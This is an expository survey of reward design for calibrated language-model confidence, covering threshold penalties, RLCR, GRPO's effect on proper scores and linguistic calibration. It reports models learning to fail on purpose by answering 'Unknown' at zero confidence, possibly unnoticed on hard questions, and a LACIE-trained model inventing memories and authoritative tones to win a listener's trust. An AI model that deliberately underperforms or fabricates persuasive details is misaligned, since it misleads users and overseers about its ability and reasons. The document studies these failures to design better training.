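When developers give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If a model has credence p in its best guess, its expected reward is p for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is better even if p is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is right. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

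Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses and gets 4 of them right, so it scores 64 to the first model's 60 but also gives users 36 false answers. Most tests of language models would rank the second model higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, a language model graded responses using a rubric under which an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will help much, since a model trained to admit ignorance would still fall on the main leaderboards.

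Right-or-wrong grading ignores any confidence that the model writes beside its answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this reward targets accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule, and predicts that it will produce overconfident models. The probabilities with which a model gives its various answers would become overconfident for much the same reason as in RLHF, because the expected reward is highest when the answer most likely to be correct gets all the probability. The reward does not encourage the model to exaggerate the confidence it writes down, but it also does not correct a model that starts out claiming 100% every time.

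### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and scoring each response as follows:

- Right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- Wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. A model with credence p expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) from answering, which is positive exactly when p > t. With t at 0.75 and a credence of 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. With t at 0.5, the model that guessed on 40 questions would score 64 − 36 = 28, below the 60 points of the model that abstained on them.

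Some school and university entrance exams have long worked this way. If a question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, t is 0.2, and blind guessing earns zero points on average. The rule also has the same form as the simplest model of epistemic value, in which believing a truth earns R points and believing a falsehood loses W. In that model, believing a statement is worthwhile when one's credence in it is above W/(R + W), which equals t when R = 1 and W = t/(1 − t).

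Earlier research on hallucination also used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the confidence threshold for answering in the question's instructions. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will do better under some thresholds and a bold one under others. If the model knows the threshold, its best policy is always to answer when its credence is above the threshold and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Testers can check for it by changing the threshold and measuring how the rates of right and wrong answers respond. The model also doesn't have to state probabilities in its answers, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

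A good incentive isn't enough if the model can't tell how likely it is to be right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with thresholds t of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. They multiplied Kalai and colleagues' points by 1 − t, so that a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. This changes the size of the scores but not how confident the model must be for answering to raise its expected score. Twelve training runs across four versions of the method produced no consistent gains.

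Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge whether each answer was right. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's confidence after calibration. On new questions from the same source, the selector let through answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. On a different set of questions, the selector beat the filter but scored worse than a system that always abstained. The reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions each, so they are weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve. The selector's failure on the different set is more worrying, because it suggests that a system can learn when to trust its answers on one kind of question without learning to do so in general.

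A single threshold also reveals little about what the model believes. With t at 0.9, a model with credence 0.85 and a model with credence 0.05 both say "I don't know", so a reader who would act on an 85% chance can't tell them apart.

### One confidence for every threshold

Different readers need different thresholds. Someone settling a bet in a pub may be content with 0.5, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want 0.99. A developer can ask the model for one confidence c instead of running a separate test for each reader. The model then counts as answering every test with a threshold below c and abstaining from the others.

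Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, develop this idea from earlier proposals. Give the test with threshold t a weight w(t), and add up the points:

reward for a right answer = ∫ w(t) dt, from 0 to c

reward for a wrong answer = −∫ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt, from 0 to c

If every weight is positive, this reward is strictly proper. The model expects to gain points only on tests whose thresholds are below its credence, and it enters exactly those tests by reporting its credence. If it reports a higher number, it also enters some tests on which it expects to lose points, and if it reports a lower one, it misses some on which it expects to gain them.

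The weight 2(1 − t) gives a particularly simple result. For a right answer, the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to c is 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)². For a wrong answer, the factor 1 − t cancels, leaving −c². So the rewards are:

- Right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²
- Wrong answer: −c²

This score gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier loss of the stated confidence. It also equals twice the average score on Terven and colleagues' version of the test over all thresholds t. That average needs no weighting because their points already include the factor 1 − t.

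Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reached the same reward more directly, by adding a Brier term to right-or-wrong grading. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For a model with credence p that reports c, the expected reward is p² − (p − c)². If the credence is 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 for reporting 0.6, 0.27 for reporting 0.9 and 0.20 for reporting 1. Reporting 0 gives a reward of 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so it is equivalent to abstaining from every test.

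### Training with the averaged reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a question, give an answer, discuss how uncertain it was, and then state a confidence. Most of the training questions came from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many of the questions to give the model something to be uncertain about. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

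| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In an experiment on mathematics problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. The model given right-or-wrong training answered 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrongly. Its calibration error and Brier loss were both 0.37, and its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, exactly as would happen if it had claimed to be certain of every answer.

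RLCR's calibration error of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, though. A model that got 62.1% of the questions right and gave that figure as its confidence every time would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier loss of 0.235. RLCR's Brier loss was 0.21, so the model had learned only a little about which of its answers were right. On the other sets of questions, its confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average, although it did better there than a separate classifier trained to predict whether the answers were right.

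Damani and colleagues also found that RLCR made the model less likely to express high confidence in contradictory answers across attempts at the same question. The reward doesn't directly encourage this coherence, since it scores each attempt separately, but a model that is 90% confident in each of two incompatible answers must be badly overconfident in at least one. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

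### When it pays to fail on purpose

RLCR needs its extra point for a right answer, even though the Brier score alone elicits the model's credence. Without that point, the reward would be −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This reward is strictly proper, but the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

Suppose the model has credence 0.4 in its best answer. If it gives that answer and honestly reports 0.4, it expects to lose 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If it writes gibberish and reports 0, it loses nothing. If it tries a random half of such questions and writes gibberish on the rest, its chance of being right falls to 0.2, and it can honestly report 0.2 and expect to lose only 0.16. Under both this score and the log score, whenever the model is less than certain of being right, it expects to do better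 by giving up than by making an honest attempt.

Strict propriety doesn't prevent this because it compares different reports about a given answer. It doesn't compare one answer with another. Tan and colleagues therefore add a condition that they call best effort: the expected reward from honest reporting must rise with the model's chance of being right. Writing c for that chance, the expected rewards are:

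| Reward | Formula | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier only | −c(1 − c) | 0 | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| 1 if right, minus twice the Brier loss | c(2c − 1) | 0 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| RLCR | c² | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

Only RLCR's expected reward rises over the whole range of credences. If the Brier term is doubled, an honest attempt has negative expected reward whenever the credence is below one half, so the model earns more by failing on purpose. More generally, if the Brier loss is multiplied by k, the model earns more by failing on purpose at every credence below 1 − 1/k. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest value for which there are no such credences.

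A quick way to check whether a strictly proper reward can favor wrong answers is to compare the rewards for a right and a wrong answer when the model reports a confidence close to 0. If the right answer gets less, the model can gain reward by being wrong. Under RLCR, both get 0. With the Brier term doubled, a right answer at confidence 0 gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the reward penalizes the model for being unexpectedly right. The check works because, when the model reports its confidence honestly, the slope of its expected reward at confidence c is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, and under a strictly proper reward this difference only grows as c rises.

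Tan and colleagues prove that a reward passes this check exactly when it is an average of threshold tests plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong ones, with the constant for right answers at least as large. The doubled Brier reward is twice RLCR, minus one point for every right answer. Without that deduction it would be harmless, because doubling a whole reward doesn't change incentives.

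To find out whether models would learn to fail, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small model, with each reward. One of their datasets was a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, which made some questions much harder than others. The model's accuracy afterwards was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
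| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 if right, minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier score alone, the model almost entirely stopped giving right answers, on this dataset and the three others. With the Brier term doubled, it gave about a sixth fewer right answers to easy questions and less than half as many to hard ones. The formula predicts this pattern, since the model's credence will more often be below one half on a hard question. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" and gave a confidence of 0.

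But training doesn't always find this strategy. The doubled Brier term did little harm on one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy on the hardest was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% for right-or-wrong training. On another set, it reduced accuracy to almost zero. Tan and colleagues don't settle why the results differed. They also warn that a model could give up on hard questions without anyone noticing, because improvement on easy ones may raise its overall accuracy at the same time.

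The model can learn this behavior without scheming. Early in training, it gives some answers with low confidence, and most of them are wrong. Under the Brier score, these wrong answers earn close to the maximum reward, so the algorithm makes whatever led to them more likely. Answering "Unknown" with confidence 0 earns the maximum every time, so once the model happens to produce that answer, the algorithm will tend to reinforce it.

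It is debatable whether a model that has learned to do this is dishonest. Its stated confidence is accurate, because "Unknown" has no chance of matching the answer key. But if the model has credence 0.4 that the answer is Paris, and no more than 0.1 in any other city, it is withholding a useful guess. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that the system considers most probable, so by their definition the model has answered dishonestly. The score doesn't reflect this, because it measures only how accurate the model's stated confidence is for the answer it gave.

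Tan and colleagues note that abstaining may be more responsible than guessing if a guess would spread falsehoods. A doubled Brier term would then be reasonable for a developer who preferred "Unknown" to any answer with less than an even chance of being right. Rewarding "Unknown" explicitly would be better, though, because the doubled Brier reward gives a false answer at confidence 0 the same score as "Unknown".

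### Taking the answer out of the model's hands

Premise 3 requires that the model's report not affect the outcome. When a model reports its confidence in its own answer, the outcome is whether that answer is right, which depends heavily on what the model chooses to answer, even if the number it reports has no effect. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't make the weather easier to predict, the model may be able to improve its score by choosing an answer whose correctness is easier to predict.

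Pérez Carballo describes a similar loophole, in which a forecaster does best by predicting only that there will be some weather tomorrow. The forecaster and the model can each choose what they are scored on, and they gain by choosing something trivial. A developer can close the loophole by fixing either the answer or the list of possible answers before scoring the model's confidence.

In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) freeze the original model and train a small addition to predict, before the model responds, how often its responses to a question will be right. The training minimizes squared error but can't change the responses, so it can't lower the error by making them worse. The addition first learns to predict how often the model's responses agree across 20 attempts, which requires no answer key. After that, about a thousand questions with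 checked answers were enough to get within roughly 2% of the performance achieved with more than 560,000. Terven and colleagues' selector is similar, as is Lovén and colleagues' proposal to have one model act and another state the confidence.

In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) give a model a question with a fixed set of options, and the model assigns a probability to each. They train it on the sum of the log and Brier scores, with no extra reward for being right, and the model does not collapse. The dataset determines which option is right, so the model can lower its expected loss only by moving its probabilities closer to the truth. The pure Brier score is therefore a good reward for a model that chooses among given options, although it causes collapse in a model that writes its own answers.

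When developers know the right option, they don't need reinforcement learning, because they can apply the proper score to the whole list of probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* explains that reinforcement learning is the right tool when they can observe only the result of the option the model chose. For example, if a system sends a customer's message to the wrong department, the company learns that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right. If the model picks each option with the probability it assigns to it, developers can restore the right incentive by subtracting that probability from the usual right-or-wrong reward of 1 or 0. On average, the training algorithm then makes the same adjustments as it would to minimize the Brier loss, but half as large.

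Most uses of a chatbot don't come with a list of answer options, and a separate confidence model has to assess another model's answers from the outside or through that model's internal activations. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR generalized better than their separate classifiers partly because one model both answered and stated its confidence, so it could use the same internal representations for both. A developer who trains one model to do both needs the best-effort condition.

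### How a training algorithm can undo a proper score

Even a reward with all the right properties produces honest reports only if the training algorithm optimizes it faithfully. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, does not. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division can turn a strictly proper reward into one that encourages overconfidence.

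A group might contain just two responses, which report probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 for an event whose true probability is 0.7. The reward is the negative of the Brier loss.

| | Chance | Lead of 0.8 over 0.7 | Lead after the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | 0.05 | 2 |
| The event does not happen | 30% | −0.15 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.01 | 0.8 |

Under the Brier score, the report of 0.8 beats 0.7 when the event happens but loses by three times as much when it doesn't, so 0.7 does slightly better on average. The division makes every win and loss the same size, so 0.8 comes out ahead because the event usually happens. By the same reasoning, 0.9 beats 0.8, and so on up to the highest probability the model can report. A strictly proper score depends on larger penalties for more confident errors, and the division removes that difference in size.

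In their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained a very simple model to predict yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories, each with its own probability, using the log score as the reward. With GRPO, the model reported the highest available probability for every category whose true probability was above one half and the lowest for every category below it, and its calibration error was 0.239. When they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the error was 0.002.

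They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting one gene in real biological experiments would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division. PPO, the older algorithm common in RLHF, also gave well-calibrated predictions. All the methods were about equally accurate in both experiments, counting a prediction as correct if it was on the right side of one half, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

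In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, all the responses in a group predicted the same event. The effect may be weaker when a model writes its own answers, because a group can then contain both right and wrong answers. But when the model gives the same answer to a question every time, its responses differ only in their confidence, as in those experiments. Damani and colleagues trained with a modified version of GRPO, and Tan and colleagues used variants without the division.

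This is a problem for the argument that strictly proper scores lead to honest models, because it assumes that training pushes a model towards the best expected score. Here the developer chose a strictly proper score and the environment supplied true outcomes, but a routine step, dividing by a standard deviation, pushed the model towards a worse expected score. The fix is easy once someone has found the cause, but nobody could have found it by examining the scoring rule alone.

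### Believing truth and avoiding error

The models that learned to answer "Unknown" at confidence 0 judged their own performance accurately, but only in the narrow sense that a student does when she hands in a blank exam and predicts a mark of zero. This is an instance of an old problem in philosophy, described by William James, who argued that belief has two conflicting aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. A person can achieve the first by believing everything or the second by believing nothing.

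When a model can only give a plain answer or abstain, the threshold t sets the balance between gaining truths and avoiding errors. At t = 0, which is right-or-wrong grading, only truths count, so the model should always guess. As t approaches 1, avoiding errors matters so much that the model should almost never answer. People can reasonably prefer different thresholds, so two honest models with the same credences might reasonably differ in which questions they answer.

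Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, argues that epistemic utility theory doesn't support the idea that two people with the same evidence could have different credences because one cares more about believing truths and the other is more afraid of error. Two diners who swapped tastes should swap orders. But suppose that two voters have credences of 0.7 and 0.6 that a candidate will win, and that they measure accuracy in different ways, both strictly proper. The voter with a credence of 0.7 expects 0.7 to be the most accurate credence by either measure, so switching measures gives her no reason to move to 0.6.

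A language model that states its credence doesn't have to decide how much its readers mind errors. The person in the pub and the pharmacist can each apply their own threshold to the same number.

James's two aims diverge again when the model chooses its own answers. Suppose one model is right about 60% of the questions but can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so it reports 0.6 every time. Another is right about only 30% but distinguishes them perfectly, so it reports 1 for the right answers and 0 for the rest. The second model does better on the Brier score alone, losing nothing while the first loses 0.24 per question on average. The first does better under RLCR, with an average reward of 0.36 to the second's 0.30. For a model that reports honestly and is calibrated, RLCR's average reward equals the square of its accuracy plus the variance of its stated confidences. RLCR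 therefore rewards the model both for getting more answers right and for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

Epistemic utility theory does not imply that this is the right balance. A developer who cares more about right answers can add a fixed bonus for each one. With a bonus of 1, the first model would lead by 0.96 to 0.60. The score stays strictly proper because the bonus does not depend on the model's stated confidence.

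## Which proper score should be used, and can it grade ordinary prose?

Under any strictly proper score, a model with a credence of 0.7 does best to report 0.7. But these scores penalize other reports differently, so they can rank two imperfect models differently, and a developer still has to choose one. Also, most of what a chatbot writes contains no probability to score.

### A score as a collection of decisions

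Suppose Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, going without it is 3 units worse for her than carrying it, and if it stays dry, carrying it is 2 units worse than leaving it at home. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. Every credence above 0.4 leads to the same choice, so for this decision 0.5 is as good as 0.9.

Other decisions have other thresholds, and Alice doesn't know which ones she will face. Let m(q) be the weight of decisions with threshold q, meaning how likely she is to face one multiplied by how much is at stake. Scale each decision so that wrongly acting costs q and wrongly failing to act costs 1 − q. If she acts on a credence of x, her total losses are:

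- If the statement is true: ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, from x to 1
- If the statement is false: ∫ q m(q) dq, from 0 to x

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) builds on a theorem about these formulas that Mark Schervish proved in 1989. The formulas give a proper score whatever the weights, and a strictly proper one if the weights are positive at practically every threshold. Apart from a few odd cases, every proper score for a yes/no question has this form. The reward that Tan and colleagues built by averaging abstention tests is one example.

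The theorem also shows what a misreport costs. Someone with credence p who acts on y instead makes the wrong choice, by her own lights, at every threshold between p and y. The expected cost of each such mistake is the distance from p to the threshold, so the total is:

∫ |q − p| m(q) dq, between p and y

Savage's method of building a score from a convex function gives the same result in another form. The function is an honest forecaster's expected score, and m(q) is its second derivative, so decisions at q count for more where the function curves more sharply.

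The table gives the weights for the Brier, log and spherical scores. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by √(x² + (1 − x)²).

| Score | Weight m(q) | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | 1 ÷ (q(1 − q)) | 4 | 11 | 101 |
| Spherical | 1 ÷ (2q² − 2q + 1)^(3/2) | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2, so the penalty for a misreport is (y − p)², as before. The log score puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, and the spherical score favors the middle. The Brier score penalizes inflating a credence from 0.99 to 0.999 exactly as much as inflating one from 0.5 to 0.509, while the log score penalizes the first about 87 times as much as the second.

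The weights can also change which source of information looks better. Levinstein imagines that Alice has credence 0.5 that her team won. She can look up who pitched, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can try a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise provides no information. By the Brier score, she should look up the pitcher (an expected loss of 0.1875, compared with 0.2). By the log score, the other source is slightly better (0.55, compared with 0.56). A developer faces the same choice when comparing a model that is moderately informative about everything with one that is certain about a few things.

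### Whose decisions count?

Levinstein uses the theorem to explain why accuracy matters. On this pragmatist view, a credence is valuable because it guides choices, and an inaccuracy measure sums up how much its holder should expect to lose by relying on it. Anyone who can't rule out any decision threshold will use a strictly proper score. This gives a reason for strict propriety, which philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake have struggled to find.

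The reading also explains why different questions might call for different scores. A homeowner will pay far more for insurance if her credence in a fire is 1% than if it is 0.01%, so for credences near zero her losses resemble the log score. But the log score no longer fits when the
chances are so small that the difference doesn't matter to her in practice, such as one in a million versus one in ten million. For rain, where most decisions depend on whether it is more likely than not, the spherical score is a closer fit.

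Levinstein's approach considerably weakens a purely epistemic foundation. It assumes an agent who maximizes expected utility and already has coherent credences, on the grounds that incoherent ones would lead her to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Accuracy dominance then can't serve as an independent argument for coherence. The measure of accuracy also depends on a person's circumstances. Whether it will rain counts for much more than whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, only because people make more decisions about rain. If Alice were certain that the umbrella decision was the only one she would ever face, she would have no reason to prefer her credence of 0.5 to one of 0.9.

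Levinstein replies that the measure is still epistemic in a derivative sense, because it evaluates a credence before its holder has any particular use for it. Philosophers who want accuracy to be valuable in itself can accept the mathematics and interpret the weights differently. Some hold that a single score, usually the Brier score, is correct for everyone. Others hold that the weights express what a person cares about as an inquirer. On that view, someone who puts heavy weight near 1 especially wants to avoid false certainty, even if she never bets on anything. This attitude to epistemic risk seems no stranger than an attitude to financial risk.

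Pettigrew has instead put such attitudes into the rule for choosing credences before one has any evidence. A very cautious person might choose the credence with the smallest worst-case loss. Under the Brier score that is 0.5, which loses 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. If the weights fell steadily from threshold 0 to zero at threshold 1, it would be about 0.42. So the choice of score can affect a cautious person's starting credence. But once she has a credence and goes by expected loss, no strictly proper score gives her a reason to report a different one.

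A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, but the pragmatist reading is more useful to her because she can find out which decisions her users make. If a model only advises on whether to run a test that is worthwhile when the probability is above 5%, its score should put most of its weight near 0.05. Users of a general chatbot make decisions at every threshold, which is a good reason to give every threshold some weight.

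### Five proper rewards

All strictly proper scores have the same optimum. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still matters which one a developer trains with, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They wrote yes/no questions about news events from July 2024 to January 2026, such as whether a certain candidate would win Portugal's presidential runoff, and used 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date, reasoned about the question and gave a probability.

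They trained five versions that differed only in the reward. Three used the log, Brier and spherical scores, and the other two used scores taken directly from Schervish's formulas, with weights shaped like beta distributions. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, with a peak at 0.125, and Beta(8,8) puts nearly all its weight around 0.5. Turtel and colleagues didn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, the step in GRPO that can turn a proper score into a reward for overconfidence. They also left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because it would have traded forecast quality against closeness to that model.

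| Reward | Brier loss | Calibration error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 |

All five trained models did better than the untrained one. For comparison, a forecaster who always gave 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have a Brier loss of 0.204. Four of the trained models have very similar Brier losses. The calibration errors vary more, and training with Beta(8,8) left the model almost as badly calibrated as before.

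With unlimited data, and a model that could learn any pattern, the five rewards should lead to the same forecasts. But this training run lasted 200 steps. At each step, the algorithm compared eight forecasts for each question and reinforced those with above-average rewards, so it responded to the gaps between rewards. If an event has a 5% chance, reporting 10% lowers the expected reward, on the scales used in training, by 0.017 under the log score, 0.0025 under the Brier score and about 0.000001 under Beta(8,8). Beta(8,8) is strictly proper, but a difference that small is too small to detect amid the randomness of the outcomes. Most of the events didn't happen, so many forecasts should have been low, where Beta(8,8) barely penalizes such errors. This probably explains much of the poor calibration. When a model can't get every question right, the weights also determine which errors lower its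 reward least.

Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each improvement came from reducing bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), reducing noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and using more of the relevant information. With the Brier reward, better use of information lowered Brier loss by an estimated 3.7% of the untrained model's loss, and reduced noise lowered it by 0.4%. With the log reward, the estimates were 1.3% for information and 2.6% for noise.

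These differences should be treated with caution because the main comparison used only one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three more times each, the log-trained models had the better average Brier loss (0.1651 compared with 0.1662), so training on the Brier score didn't reliably give the best Brier score. The log-trained models were also better calibrated on average (0.043 compared with 0.066), though one of them was worse calibrated than one of the Brier-trained models. The contrast between information and noise persisted.

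The versions also used different amounts of computing power, since the one with the longest responses produced about seven times as many tokens as the one with the shortest. Turtel and colleagues used the same settings for every reward, which may have suited some rewards better than others, and they studied one model on one kind of question. A developer could reasonably conclude that the log and Brier scores are both sound choices and that a strictly proper score is a bad choice if it puts almost no weight where most of the answers lie.

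### Scoring what a reader concludes

All these rewards are computed from a number, and ordinary prose seldom contains one. Supervised fine-tuning applies the log score to prose, but token by token. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, point out that this method can score "I don't know" below a wrong answer just because few of the example answers contain that phrase.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) grades prose by scoring the forecasts readers make after reading it. It calls a model linguistically calibrated if its text leads readers to make calibrated forecasts. In training, the model writes a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question with a known answer. A reader then sees the paragraph and the question, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave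 to the correct answer. If the model's credence in an answer is 0.7, it maximizes its expected reward by writing a paragraph that leads the reader to give that answer a probability of 0.7.

Band and colleagues first taught Llama 2 7B to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had a stronger model summarize them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama on the summaries. For the reinforcement learning, they replaced the human reader with two models, one that listed the answers a paragraph suggested and one that gave each answer a probability.

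Readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the model's text than from that of a version trained only to be correct, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions that the training hadn't covered. The model also learned to state its confidence in claims when writing biographies, such as 75% for one claim about an engineer's career and 50% for another.

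The method's reward depends on what the reader concludes, whatever the words literally mean. If readers treated every "70%" as 60%, a model with a credence of 0.7 would do best to write a higher figure. I think most people would call the higher figure honest if everyone understood the convention, and dishonest if some readers took it literally. With a mixed audience, a number is usually safer than a phrase like "fairly likely", which one reader may take as 60% and another as 80%. Real readers also draw on what they already know, which Band and colleagues told theirs to ignore.

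Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, use a simpler reader, who only accepts or rejects an answer. They had a model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model, the listener, accepted or rejected each response based on how confident it sounded, with the answer blanked out. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one ranked highest, rejecting a right answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong one ranked lowest. They then paired the responses and used DPO to train the model towards the better one in each pair.

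In Schervish's terms, LACIE puts all the weight on one threshold. Its ranking implies that an answer should sound acceptable only if the model's credence exceeds some threshold above one half. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, but if it were three times as bad, the threshold would be 0.75. LACIE then wouldn't reward the model for making a credence of 0.8 sound different from one of 0.99.

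It still helped people reject wrong answers. Five annotators judged answers to about 80 questions that they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers and 31 right ones from the original model, compared with 17 wrong and 30 right from the trained model. The trained model also hedged more. In a separate automated test, it gave no answer to about 25% of questions, up from 1%, although its training data contained no examples of declining to answer.

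When the model was right, it often added details or took an authoritative tone. Asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it gave the month, claimed 100% confidence and added "Duh." The added details are worrying because LACIE checks only the short answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models invent backstories, such as a memory of seeing a film in the theater. If an invented memory helps persuade the listener to accept a right answer, the training rewards it. The listener then trusts the answer more but has a false belief about why the model gave it.

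### Scoring a text against a list of points

Wu and Hartline score written peer reviews of homework without using a reader's forecast. Students review each other's work, and an instructor reviews it too. A language model first turns the instructor's reviews for an assignment into a list of points, such as whether a proof has a base case. It then records whether each student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it. A proper score compares these entries with the instructor's review of the same homework, treating a point the student doesn't mention as a report of the base rate.

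Suppose the base case is missing from 20% of the homework. Under one rule they tested, in the version that Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, set out, the scores are:

| What the review says | Base case missing | Base case present |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | 1 | 0.375 |
| It is present | 0 | 0.625 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework has an expected score of 0.5 whatever she writes. Wu and Hartline prove more generally that she can't expect a higher score than she would get by writing "I don't know", even if the language model misreads reviews and she words hers to exploit its mistakes. In their experiments, the scores matched students' overall course grades better than the instructor's own marks for the reviews did.

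Guaranteeing that students who have read the homework will be sincere requires stronger assumptions. The language model must interpret the reviews correctly, and each student must either know the truth about a point or know nothing beyond the base rate. Without the second assumption, the rule can reward overstatement. A student with credence 0.3 that the base case is missing expects a score of 0.56 for flatly asserting that it is, and only 0.5 for silence. She does best to assert something she thinks is probably false, because she thinks it is more likely than the base rate suggests. Language models are often only partly confident, so a developer would need a rule that also gives credit for words like "possibly". The rule also scores reviews against the instructor's review instead of the truth, so the best review is a forecast of what the instructor will say.

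A proper score may also rank reviews differently from people. To address this, Lu and colleagues choose, from all the proper scores that grade a review point by point, the one closest to the instructor's marks. Human preferences then affect only how much each point counts, so a sincere review remains the best one. For one assignment, points about correctness counted a lot and points about clarity hardly at all. In RLHF, human preferences can distort a model's reports because they add a reward that depends on the report.

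The correlation with the instructor's marks rose to 0.717, from 0.294 for the best earlier rule. The new figure is probably too high, because there were only about 23 reviews per assignment, the method fits six numbers for every point on the list, and the main text describes no separate set of reviews for testing.

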